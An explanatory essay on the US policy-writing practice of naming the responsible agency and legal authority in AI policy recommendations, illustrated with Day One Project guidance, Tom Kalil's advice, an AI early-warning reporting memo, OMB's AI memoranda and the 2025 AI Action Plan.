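# Naming the responsible actor and the legal authority in AI policy recommendations

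## What does the rule ask for, and where does it come from?

Some policy writers in the United States hold that a policy recommendation should state what the government ought to do, who in the government should do it, and which law, order or budget power allows them to. They treat a recommendation that lacks the last two as unfinished. The Day One Project, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) program that helps outside experts write short proposals for government, has made this practice well known. It is now common in American writing on AI policy, where Congress has not created a single regulator and many agencies each have some of the authority.

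Suppose a report on AI safety says that the government should encourage research on detecting deceptive AI systems. Few readers would object, but no official would have a specific task. A writer who follows the rule might instead say that the director of the National Science Foundation should open a $10 million prize competition for methods that detect when an AI model is misleading its user. The writer would cite the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, in which Congress allowed every federal agency to sponsor prizes of up to $50 million. This recommendation could be wrong in more ways, since the foundation may be a poor host for the contest, or a prize may be a poor way to fund this kind of research. But someone at the foundation could look up the act, check the sum and answer yes or no.

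The *responsible actor* is the specific agency, office, official or congressional committee that a recommendation asks to act, here the foundation's director. The *legal authority* is the statute, executive order, delegated power or appropriation that permits or requires the actor to take the step, here the 2010 act. The *policy instrument* is the document or process that carries out the step. It may be a bill, a rule, an executive order, agency guidance, a call for grant proposals or, in this case, the published rules of the contest. An actor has *existing authority* when it already has the power to take the step without a new law from Congress. Authority and instrument are easy to confuse because one document can be both. For example, an executive order is the President's instrument and also part of the receiving agency's authority to act.

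### Where an agency's powers come from

Congress creates most federal agencies by statute and decides in the statute what they may do, so an agency cannot act simply because something seems useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, explains in *Government Auditing Standards* that laws and regulations usually set out what must be done, who must do it, for what purpose and for whom, along with any limits on funding. Some statutes grant very little power. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which published *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), is a federal body that may study how agencies work and recommend improvements, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

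A statute commonly gives a power to the head of a department, who delegates it to a bureau or office, so the right addressee for a recommendation may be several levels below the official Congress named. The President can direct agencies by executive order or memorandum, but only within the powers that the Constitution and statutes already give, so an order cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld. Even an agency with a clear mandate can spend only what Congress has appropriated for the purpose.

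A proposal from the Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, shows several of these layers at once. It called for a presidential memorandum telling executive departments, or perhaps their chief AI officers, to complete an inventory of their statutory authorities. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the President's behalf, had first asked for that inventory in an earlier memorandum, M-21-06. Under the proposal, the President signs, the memorandum is the instrument, and the departments do the work. The inventory would list the laws under which each agency could already regulate private companies' use of AI. For the chief AI officers, the proposal relied on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, as any president can do with a predecessor's order.

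### The Day One Project and its "customer"

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) started the Day One Project in 2019. Daniel Correa, its director in the early years, recalled in a March 2024 FAS article that the original pitch was to have 100 actionable science and technology ideas ready for whoever won the presidency by the first day of the term in January 2021. The organizers did not know who would win, so they looked for ideas that could draw support from both parties. *About the Day One Project*, an early description by FAS staff, reports a year of workshops with more than 250 veteran policymakers, covering almost every federal agency with a large science mission. The staff wanted ideas that an administration could pursue in its first days and months. That deadline partly explains the form of the proposals, since one that still needs months of legal and administrative work is of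 little use to someone who has just taken office.

The project also ran an open call, and it told applicants that they did not need to be experts in policymaking. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asks them for the idea and its supporting research, the problem it would solve, the reason to act now, and what becomes possible if it succeeds. Applicants must also explain who the "customer" for the idea is and what steps that customer should take, according to FAS's *Democratizing the policymaking process*. The current guidance, FAS's *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, explains the term as "customer or decision-maker". FAS wants memos to equip these people to act, not just raise awareness of a problem. The earlier guidance set the length at two to three pages, under 1,000 words, with a plan of action for the federal government after the description of the problem.

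Finding the customer is the hard part for many applicants. Grace Wickerson, who joined the project while working on a doctorate in materials science, described the federal government to the Federation of American Scientists as a daunting conglomerate: "It's very hard to know where you can actually make a substantial impact." The rule makes the author do that searching, which would otherwise be left to an official or not done at all.

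### Tom Kalil's questions

Tom Kalil worked on science and technology policy in the White House for 16 years, under Presidents Clinton and Obama. His writings and interviews contain the fullest account of why an idea needs a named actor. He has close ties to the Day One Project. Correa had worked in the same White House science office under Obama, FAS publishes Kalil's columns, and the project's early partners included Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy Kalil joined after leaving government.

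In one of those columns Kalil asks the reader to imagine a magic laptop on which any press release comes true. The writer has to supply a headline stating the goal, some paragraphs of context, and a short account of what each participant has promised, worded as "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". The organizations can be agencies, Congress, companies, foundations or universities. The only limit is that each must plausibly be both willing and able to do its part, so a company will not agree to something directly against its shareholders' interests. A government agency's ability to act depends largely on money, staff and legal authority, the last of which the rule asks recommendations to name.

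At the White House, Kalil posed the same test by asking people to imagine that the President has given them fifteen minutes in the Oval Office and offers to call anyone on the planet. Whom should the President call, and what should he ask them to do? Kalil publicly asked a version of this question as early as April 2019, in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

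Kalil asked because many people came to tell him that their subject was very important and deserved more attention from policymakers, but they did not always have a specific answer when he asked what they wanted the administration to consider doing. Some had the kernel of a good idea, which he had to draw out with a series of questions. This is one official's recollection, unsupported by any count of visitors, but it fits what he told Wiblin and Harris, that people in government have more to do than they have time for and do not welcome a caller who brings another task. Kalil applied the same lesson when he needed his boss to win over a cabinet member. He drafted the email and asked only that his boss read it and send it.

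The choice of agency matters too, because agencies differ in what they can easily do. Kalil's example was someone who wants more federal research on AI safety or pandemics. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a budget of about $3.5 billion at the time and ended each project after four years, which freed roughly a quarter of its money for new work every year. The National Science Foundation, he said, will fund physics forever, so anyone who wants it to take up something new generally has to find it more money. By that reasoning, the foundation's director has the authority to run the prize in the opening example, under a law Kalil worked on with Congress, but would still have to find the $10 million.

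Kalil's advice about instruments follows from the question of who acts. He told the newsletter Statecraft (*Three Principles for Running a White House Office*) that officials change the world by issuing documents, and that a document's name depends on who signs it. The President issues executive orders, Congress passes legislation, regulators issue notices of proposed rulemaking, and funding agencies issue requests for proposals. His team's maxim was to "talk to who owns the paper", meaning the person who has the relevant draft open on a screen. He gave a cautionary example from his own office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose power is mainly advisory. Someone would offer to write a report on gaps in federal research, spend a long time on workshops and clearance by other agencies, and put the result online. Kalil would ask what was supposed to happen next.

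In 2024 Kalil turned these habits into a checklist, which the Federation of American Scientists published as *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas*. NASA and the Defense Department use a "technology readiness" scale to rate how close a technology is to use, and Kalil proposed that policy ideas can be more or less ready in the same way. Most of his twelve questions concern the merit of the idea, such as the root cause of the problem, past attempts to solve it, and the evidence for each option. Others concern its execution: which policy instruments the idea requires, who would have to approve and implement it, and which documents officials need to make the decision and carry it out. The people who approve an idea may not be the ones who implement it, as when Congress approves the money and an agency runs the program. Kalil's examples of documents range from decision memos and budget proposals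 to job descriptions and prize rules.

None of the twelve questions explicitly asks which law gives the actor its power. A writer who answers the question about documents fully will often find the law anyway, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires a notice of proposed rulemaking to refer to the legal authority behind it. *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a later version of the checklist from Kalil's present organization, Renaissance Philanthropy, adds that the goal determines the instrument. A regulation has to go through a published draft and public comment, whereas a research program shared by several agencies may need a joint request for proposals and a memorandum of understanding. Renaissance Philanthropy also calls it a myth that policy change requires legislation, which is one reason writers in this tradition look for existing authority before they ask Congress for more.

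### Older and wider versions

Government auditors worked to a similar standard decades before the Day One Project. In paragraph 9.28 of the 2018 revision of its auditing standards, GAO calls recommendations effective when auditors address them to parties with the authority to act. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. GAO announced major changes to the standards for quality management and financial audits, but none to the chapter on recommendations. In that chapter, GAO also tells government audit organizations to send copies of their reports, as appropriate, to officials who may be responsible for acting on the recommendations.

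GAO sorts its own recommendations this way. In a list of measures that would save money, it asks the Department of Education to obtain data to verify the incomes of student-loan borrowers who report earning nothing. It addresses Congress about FirstNet, the public-safety broadband network, because the network's current authorities expire in 2027. It also asks Congress to clarify the Energy Department's authority to decide how to classify some of the nuclear waste at the Hanford site in Washington State. The auditor's test covers whom a recommendation is addressed to, but it doesn't require the auditor to cite the statute that gives the addressee its power.

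A policy group for Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign collected ideas on a form headed *Day One Action*. It had fields for the policy change, "including vehicle for policy change, such as EO" (executive order), and the agency that would drive the work. Other fields covered the reason for acting on the first day, the Trump administration's record on the issue and the candidate's own promises, all in under two pages. The form therefore had fields for the actor and the instrument, but none for the legal authority behind them. The people involved overlapped with the Day One Project, one of whose technical editors had served on several Biden policy committees, but this isn't evidence that either group copied the other.

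The most complete statement of the rule comes from a university course. In *Policy Memo Instructions*, Judge-Lord (2020) tells political science students that their readers must have the authority to take the proposed action, and adds, "Be very explicit about what authority you are expecting them to use". South Africa's Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation (DPME, 2021) links the use of government evaluations largely to the quality of their recommendations and the process for developing them. It wants the resulting improvement plans to specify activities, time frames and responsible individuals. Most American versions of the rule are less specific about who should act.

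### How strict the rule is

By convention, careful FAS authors name an actor and a legal authority in every recommendation, but the full rule is not a published condition of acceptance. FAS asks plainly for the actor and more loosely for the authority. Its 2025 call for AI memos, the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Sprint*, includes a question about relevant "policies, programs, or legal tools". The firmest wording is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Colorado Future Systems Policy Sprint*, a 2026 call for proposals to Colorado's state government. It describes the customer as the "decision maker with the power to implement your idea" and asks authors to identify the specific executive or legislative levers. Neither call requires a statutory citation for each recommendation, and no template or style guide for Day One memos appears to be public.

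The project's first memos accordingly varied in how specifically they named an actor. In October 2020 one author wanted the next chair of the Federal Communications Commission to add a second monthly meeting of commissioners, according to a one-line summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive*, while another addressed only "the next administration". A September 2020 summary in the same archive describes a strategy against catastrophic wildfire without naming anyone to carry it out. A busy official would have seen these summaries first, but they are weak evidence about the memos because a single line can leave out an actor the memo names.

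## How does a writer find the right actor and authority for an AI proposal?

Most AI proposals start as a worry, which the writer has to turn into a task for someone with the power to carry it out. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo that Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote for the federation's call for ideas on AI legislation. They worried that a company might discover a dangerous ability in a new model, such as breaking into computer systems without human help, and the officials who could prepare would hear about it too late.

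The writer starts by stating the action as a verb with an object. "Improve awareness of dangerous AI capabilities" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether an official had done it. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted a government office to receive, sort and pass on reports about what new models can do. They also wanted Congress to make the developers of advanced models send those reports, and to pick agencies to lead working groups on particular threats. Separating these actions helps because they need different powers. An office can usually read a report that a company volunteers, but it needs a law that lets it demand one.

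Next, the writer looks for whoever already does the work closest to what the proposal calls for. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked out a procedure for people outside government. They chose a sector, transportation, narrowed it to commercial aviation, and picked two uses of AI, one in air traffic control and one in aircraft onboard systems. Then they worked down from the Department of Transportation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to the FAA offices that oversee each use, and to the powers those offices rely on. An adviser inside a department could run the search in reverse, starting from the department's offices.

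Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA could already govern AI in both uses, though it would have to update its procedures for software, testing and pilot licensing, among others. They admit that specialists would probably find powers they had missed, and that some general-purpose chatbots may not fall clearly under any agency's authority. The second problem is serious for an early warning system, which focuses on general-purpose models.

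Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. BIS already received some reports on dangerous capabilities, its staff knew about AI and computer hardware, and it had contacts among the companies that supply computing power. They also listed other possible hosts, so a reader who objects to BIS can turn to another. The AI Safety Institute, also in the Commerce Department, was not a regulator, so companies might have been less nervous about reporting to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already ran a system for sharing information on cyber threats. An Energy Department office had access to the national laboratories but was much smaller.

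### Finding the power

Few statutes mention AI, so the writer usually looks for a general power broad enough to cover it. The FAA, for example, is responsible for setting minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers. As an article from the Council on Foreign Relations points out, that power applies whether or not an AI system is on board.

In M-21-06, OMB asked agencies to list their legal powers that could apply to AI, but only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*. The department listed laws that could apply to AI even though they don't mention it, including laws on civil rights, education and industrial safety.

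The right actor and authority are harder to find for the most capable general-purpose models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the Defense Production Act and the export control regulations among the most promising existing authorities. It also concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing these models would almost certainly need new legislation.

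BIS got its reports through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. *The White House*, a chapter of the Center for American Progress report (Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp et al., 2024), explains that the act lets the President obtain information from any person when he needs it to administer the act or to study the country's industrial base. President Biden used this power in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training and safety tests (Executive Order 14110). The department then passed the power to BIS.

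### May or shall, and with what money?

After finding a power, the writer checks whether Congress wrote "may" or "shall". If Congress wrote "may", as in the prize law from the National Science Foundation example, the official can lawfully decline to use the power, so the writer has to persuade the official to use it. If Congress wrote "shall", the writer can point to a duty, although the official often still decides how to fulfill it.

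Shaw and colleagues recommend that OMB revise its government-wide guidance on grants so that agencies consider the AI risks of an applicant's project. They cite one statute that allows OMB to issue guidelines on grants and contracts, and another that requires it to set financial management policies for the executive branch. Neither passage they cite requires those policies to address AI.

The writer also checks who currently holds the power. BIS had the information power only while a president chose to delegate it.

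A writer also needs to check appropriations, because Congress can authorize spending in one law and never appropriate the full amount in another. A 2026 House bill would authorize $20 million a year for the government's AI testing center, whereas Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment for $100 million.

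Kraprayoon and colleagues handled the cost well. They estimated it at $8 million a year initially, enough to process between 100 and 1,000 reports, and expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies. They also identified a hiring power that the office could use to recruit AI specialists quickly.

A request for new money belongs with OMB while it is preparing the budget, or with the appropriations committees in Congress, and usually not with the office that would spend the money. Former officials explain in the Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* that executive branch staff generally understand the Anti-Lobbying Act to forbid them from seeking extra appropriations. Staff are also expected to keep to the President's budget request.

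### The instrument and the committee

The choice of legal instrument depends on who has the power to act. Kraprayoon and colleagues' main request was for Congress to "assign and fund an agency office within the BIS", which required a statute. They noted that the President could set up the working groups alone, by executive order or directive. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could meanwhile work with industry on a common format for the reports. If Congress did nothing, an outside body such as MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, could collect voluntary reports from companies.

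When no existing authority covers the action, the request goes to Congress, and the writer should name the committee. The early warning memo is addressed only to "Congress". The right committee would depend largely on the host agency. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls, and therefore much of BIS's work. House Science and Senate Commerce oversee NIST, which housed the AI Safety Institute. The request for the $8 million would go to the appropriations subcommittees that fund the Commerce Department.

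The memo also leaves open which existing law the new provisions would amend and who would lead most of the working groups. It suggests the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks and CISA for cyber threats to infrastructure. The AI Safety Institute would temporarily take any threat without a lead agency. These gaps are reasonable in a short memo, but committee staff would have to fill them before drafting a bill.

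### What happened to the reporting duties

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to implement the executive order's reporting duties. Companies would have reported quarterly on plans to train AI models or acquire large computing clusters, as described in Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to implement. The revocation date comes from a notice by Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, closing its tracker of the order.

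Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duties, or that a court might reject this use of the Defense Production Act, and they gave these risks as a reason for Congress to legislate. Their central request still stood after the revocation, since Congress can pass a law without an executive order. But their first reason for choosing BIS, that it already received the reports, no longer held.

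Anyone revising the memo now would have to look again for an actor already doing something similar, and might find one among the state governments. California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and the memo called for warning beforehand, but these laws are now a better precedent for compulsory reporting than a revoked order.

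### Could OMB order agencies to stop using an AI system?

In 2024, OMB defended its authority in a dispute over a draft memorandum that told agencies to stop using AI systems that did not meet its rules for managing risk. OMB received 208 written comments on the draft, and one commenter doubted that it had the statutory power to give such an order.

OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directed it to issue a memorandum to agency heads about their use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act, which required it to find a way to handle any other concern its director considered relevant to the proper use of AI. It added that these laws complemented its older power to set binding policy on the government's information technology. None of the passages it quoted mentions ordering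 an agency to switch something off. OMB inferred that power from broad wording, which is a common way to defend an agency's action but leaves room for argument.

Some commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budget approvals depend on compliance. In the same reply, OMB declined to commit to that, partly because the relevant statutes and orders did not specify such a penalty.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought, OMB's director, cites the same two statutes and adds two of President Trump's executive orders. He also kept the order to stop, which applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must safely discontinue any such system that does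 not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The stop rule outlived a change of president and the BIS reporting duties did not, partly because Congress had required OMB to issue a memorandum on AI but had never required anyone to collect reports on new models. The statutes obliged OMB to write something, but its new leadership chose to keep this particular rule. A later director could read the statutes more narrowly.

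### Starting from the statute

A writer can also begin with a law and ask what it would allow. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, did this in June 2024 for the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators. They described what each was already doing about AI, listed the statutes it could use, and made recommendations, more than 80 in all.

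Shaw and colleagues' proposal on federal contractors is one of the most developed. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the President set policies that promote economy and efficiency in government purchasing. They proposed that the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, use this power to protect contractors' employees from badly designed AI management tools. Contractors would have to test the tools before using them and tell workers when the tools affect them. The proposal identifies the actor, the statute and the instrument. It would also affect many people, since federal contractors employ about one in five American workers.

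Earlier presidents had used the purchasing law to ban discrimination and to make contractors check new employees' immigration status, and courts had upheld both. But three appeals courts blocked the Biden administration's COVID-19 vaccination rule for contractors' staff, and a Texas court blocked its $15 minimum wage in three states, although another appeals court upheld that wage for some recreation workers. Shaw and colleagues argued that their AI rule differed from the vaccination rule because it would bind only employers, whereas one of the courts had objected to the government controlling the conduct of contractors' employees. They also argued that it would cost contractors less than a wage increase.

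This is a fair reading of the cases, but it comes from people who want the rule, and a judge could follow the Texas court instead. The proposal also took its list of sensitive AI uses from the OMB memorandum that M-25-21 replaced ten months later. The purchasing law is still in force, but a writer reviving the idea would have to rewrite the rule to use the new memorandum's categories.

### Shared tasks and renamed offices

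Some tasks involve several agencies. A company that wants to photograph the Earth from orbit deals with the FAA for the launch, the Federal Communications Commission for radio spectrum and debris, and the Commerce Department for the cameras. Writers often respond to such overlap by recommending a new working group. The former officials writing for the Federation of American Scientists think this usually passes the decision to people with reasons to avoid it, because agencies protect their legal powers and dilute anything that might bind them later. Their example is a 2022 National Academies report on protecting American technology, whose four recommendations called for six new government processes. They would rather advisers state the outcome they want and the authorities needed to achieve it.

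That advice is sound, but a recommendation may still have several addressees. In October 2026, two senators wrote to two officials to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The officials were the Director of National Intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, and the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A writer can split such a request into separate tasks, one for each power, and name a single lead. The early warning memo does this with its central office and specialist working groups.

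An office's name and mission can also change. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. After that, a memo asking the old institute to study bias might not have had a plausible reader, though one about weapons risks still would have. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a statutory basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported. The center has stayed inside NIST, so a recommendation to NIST's director that proposed the center as host would have stayed usable longer than one addressed to the institute alone.

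It's usually unwise to go further and name a person. Some commenters asked OMB to make agencies publicly identify the officer responsible for each part of their AI compliance plans. OMB declined because staff and duties change and a fixed list would cause confusion.

### Powers that courts may reject

Two Supreme Court decisions have made existing authority a less secure basis for AI rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a step of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, as they had for forty years.

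The Center for American Progress published its report shortly before *Loper Bright* and expected the ruling. It argued that advocates would, more than ever, have to base their proposals on careful analysis of statutes, and admitted that it had not assessed the litigation risk of each of its recommendations.

A writer can ask Congress to give an agency explicit power over the details most likely to change. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted reporting to apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and wanted the law to let officials change that threshold as the technology developed. With such a clause, an agency would not have to argue that the old threshold implied a new one.

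Another option is to rely less on compulsion. *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts* (2024), a Fortune article by CSET researchers published two weeks after *Loper Bright*, recommended incentives for companies to report AI incidents. Companies that report voluntarily have no order to challenge in court, but some may choose not to report.

Agencies can also limit the damage in advance, as Vought did by stating that if a court blocked one provision of M-25-21, the rest should stay in force. However, a free-speech challenge could succeed even against a rule that Congress had plainly authorized. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges under the First and Fourteenth Amendments as well as those from administrative law.

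Judge-Lord (2023) writes in *Policy Memo Template* that readers "must see themselves as having the authority", and that an agency official, unlike a legislator, cannot propose legislation. But he allows a proposal to fall in a legal gray area, as long as the official thinks it worth the time. He wrote this before *Loper Bright*, and how well this advice holds up depends on whom the action would bind. A gray area is a serious weakness in a rule for AI companies, which can afford to sue. It matters less for a policy like M-25-21, which governs only the agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no new rights or duties, so few people outside government would have grounds to challenge it in court.

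## How widely is the rule followed in AI policy writing?

People who write to the US government about AI now often name the office they want to act, but they seldom cite the law that would authorize it to do so. No one seems to have counted across the whole field, so the evidence comes from FAS's instructions to its authors, one large set of public comments and a few government plans.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the riskiest AI experiments. Three weeks later it published its advice to governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The paper's seven headline recommendations include mandatory audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. None of the seven names an office that should act, and the full text usually addresses "governments".

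The brief is fairly precise about substance. For example, the institute wanted any new national AI laboratories to reserve at least 25% of their resources for technical safety projects. It also identified some of the relevant American offices. It noted that BIS required licenses to export many components for advanced computing, but only to certain destinations, so the bureau had little information about large training runs inside the United States. The institute then recommended that all large suppliers of such components, and of cloud computing, check who their customers are. It did not say whether BIS should impose the checks, or whether a law on exports could apply to a sale between two American companies. The institute also pointed out that none of the National Science Foundation's AI research institutes worked on the large-scale risks of powerful systems, then asked for more public funding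 without directing the request to the foundation or Congress.

The brief was meant for readers in many countries and could not have cited every country's statutes in 14 pages. But an American official who agreed with all of it would still have had to work out which parts were her responsibility.

### Who must comply, and who must make them

A proposal to regulate companies has to specify who must act, what they must do, who judges whether they have done it, and what happens if they haven't. Here, "who must act" means the regulated company, while the "customer" in FAS's guidance is the official who would impose the rule. A writer can describe one in detail and forget the other. Some proposals, like the prize competition in the opening example, have no regulated party.

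The Future of Life Institute was clearer about which companies it meant. It wanted audits for models that are general-purpose, trained on large amounts of computing power, or likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing such a model. The institute didn't say how much computing power counts as large or who would accredit the auditors. The second omission is a bigger problem, because officials could choose a number later, but no company can pass or fail an audit until someone accredits the auditors.

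North Carolina's Senate Bill 735 is more specific, identifying both the regulated party and the government actor. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as requiring AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and authorizing the attorney general to enforce that requirement. The bill was still in committee in September 2026.

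### What FAS has asked of its AI authors

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) chose Congress as the actor in advance for its 2024 sprint on AI legislation. Its call for ideas, *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, asked for "legislative proposals rather than memos targeted at federal agencies". FAS explained that the executive branch had been busy with AI while Congress had passed none of the many AI frameworks and bills before it.

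When a recommendation is addressed to Congress, its author has to find a committee and a host agency instead of an existing legal power. Authors were asked in the call how Congress could support the federal offices already working on AI standards, export enforcement and civil rights, which at least pointed them toward a host agency. They were not asked for a committee.

*New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists the sprint's 15 memos. Six concern education, and three, including the early warning memo, concern trust and risk. FAS's short descriptions name an institution for some of the ideas, such as a National Science Foundation program to train teachers and a foundation to support NIST's work. One title names COPPA 2.0, a proposed update to the children's online privacy law. Other proposals,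 including one for an AI incident reporting system, are listed without an institution or a law, though the memos themselves may name both.

The Federation of American Scientists accepted proposals for federal, state, local, tribal or territorial government in its call for memos on fair and trustworthy AI, which closed in November 2025. It asked each applicant to identify the "primary policymaking audience", such as a state department of education or a city's chief technology officer, and to explain why that was the right jurisdiction. That question is worth asking about AI in schools, housing or public benefits, where a federal agency may have money to offer but little control over daily decisions.

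The form also included a question about applicants' experience with "policy levers", its term for the mechanisms that bring about change in government. Applicants without this experience had to explain what levers are and give examples. Together, this question and the one about existing legal tools come close to covering the full rule. But an application form can't show how many of the finished memos cite a law.

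### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump told the Office of Science and Technology Policy to develop an AI Action Plan. The office asked the public for ideas and received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations and label each with an "assignee", the part of government it was directed to. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports the results, which are the best available measurement of whom AI policy writers address.

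About 93% of the submissions came from individuals. Most of these were very short, and nearly all were about copyright. IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations.

About 12% of the recommendations focused on the Department of Commerce. Of the recommendations with a specific assignee, 10% went to the Executive Office of the President. IFP lists the National Science Foundation at 7% and the Department of Defense at 6%, apparently on the same basis. NIST, which is part of Commerce, received the most recommendations of any individual office, with about 6% of those that had an assignee, or 8% including the AI Safety Institute.

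IFP did not publish the share of recommendations with no assignee, which is the figure most needed to test how widely the rule is followed. The published percentages show only how often writers chose each office when they named one. The Executive Office's 10% would be nearly 480 recommendations if every recommendation had an assignee, but about 240 if only half did.

IFP's assignee label is also looser than the rule, since it identifies the office or agency a recommendation "was focused on". A complaint about chip exports might get the label for BIS even if its author never asked the bureau to do anything. IFP reported nothing about legal authority. Its database sorts recommendations by topic, type of organization and intended agency, according to the Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025). Some respondents evidently considered legal authority, since IFP's summary mentions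 proposals to use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits for energy projects.

The practice can be uneven even within one submission. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a technology policy think tank, suggested in its summary that the government "task OMB" with writing standard contract terms for AI and direct NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop ways of evaluating AI systems after release. In the same list, it called for economic partnerships with African nations without saying who should arrange them. None of these three summary items cites a law.

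In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool for comparing AI proposals. The tool scores each text by how strongly it emphasizes safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. A proposal could score highly on all five without naming anyone to carry it out, so the scores don't measure whether proposals follow the rule.

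### The plan the White House wrote

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It contains 103 recommended actions, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives the same total. About three quarters of the actions name a federal body, based on the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. Many open with the assignment, as in "Led by the Department of the Treasury". A few mention an agency without putting it in charge, so the share with a clear lead is somewhat lower. The four actions on the electric grid name no agency, although one calls for reforming power markets.

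Citations of law are much rarer. Nine of the 103 actions name a statute, and the purpose of the citation varies.

| Action | Body named | Statute | What the statute does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether state AI rules obstruct the Federal Communications Commission | Federal Communications Commission | Communications Act of 1934 | Gives the powers that state rules might obstruct |
| Clarify that employers can pay for AI training tax-free | Treasury | Internal Revenue Code, section 132 | Contains the provision to interpret |
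| Pilot new ways to retrain workers | Labor, Commerce | Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act; Public Works and Economic Development Act | Supplies existing authority |
| Invest in manufacturing technology | Defense, Commerce, Energy, National Science Foundation | Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act; Defense Production Act, Title III | Supplies existing authority, along with other powers |
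| Issue rules on access to federal data | OMB | Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 | Requires the rules |
| Speed up permits for data centers (four actions) | No lead named | National Environmental Policy Act, Clean Water Act, Clean Air Act and others | Sets the procedures to change or use more widely |

Only three of the actions, on retraining, manufacturing and federal data, clearly name both a responsible body and a statute that lets or requires it to take the step. Two more, on OMB's review of regulations that hinder AI and the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, refer to an executive order. Another places a new intelligence standard under an existing intelligence directive. Even counting all six, which is generous, about one action in seventeen meets the full rule.

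Failing to cite a law is less of a fault in a president's plan than in an outsider's memo, because the agencies work for him and their lawyers know their own statutes. For instance, America's AI Action Plan directs NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and cites no law. But *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee staff briefing for a hearing on the plan, notes that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had tasked NIST with creating that framework.

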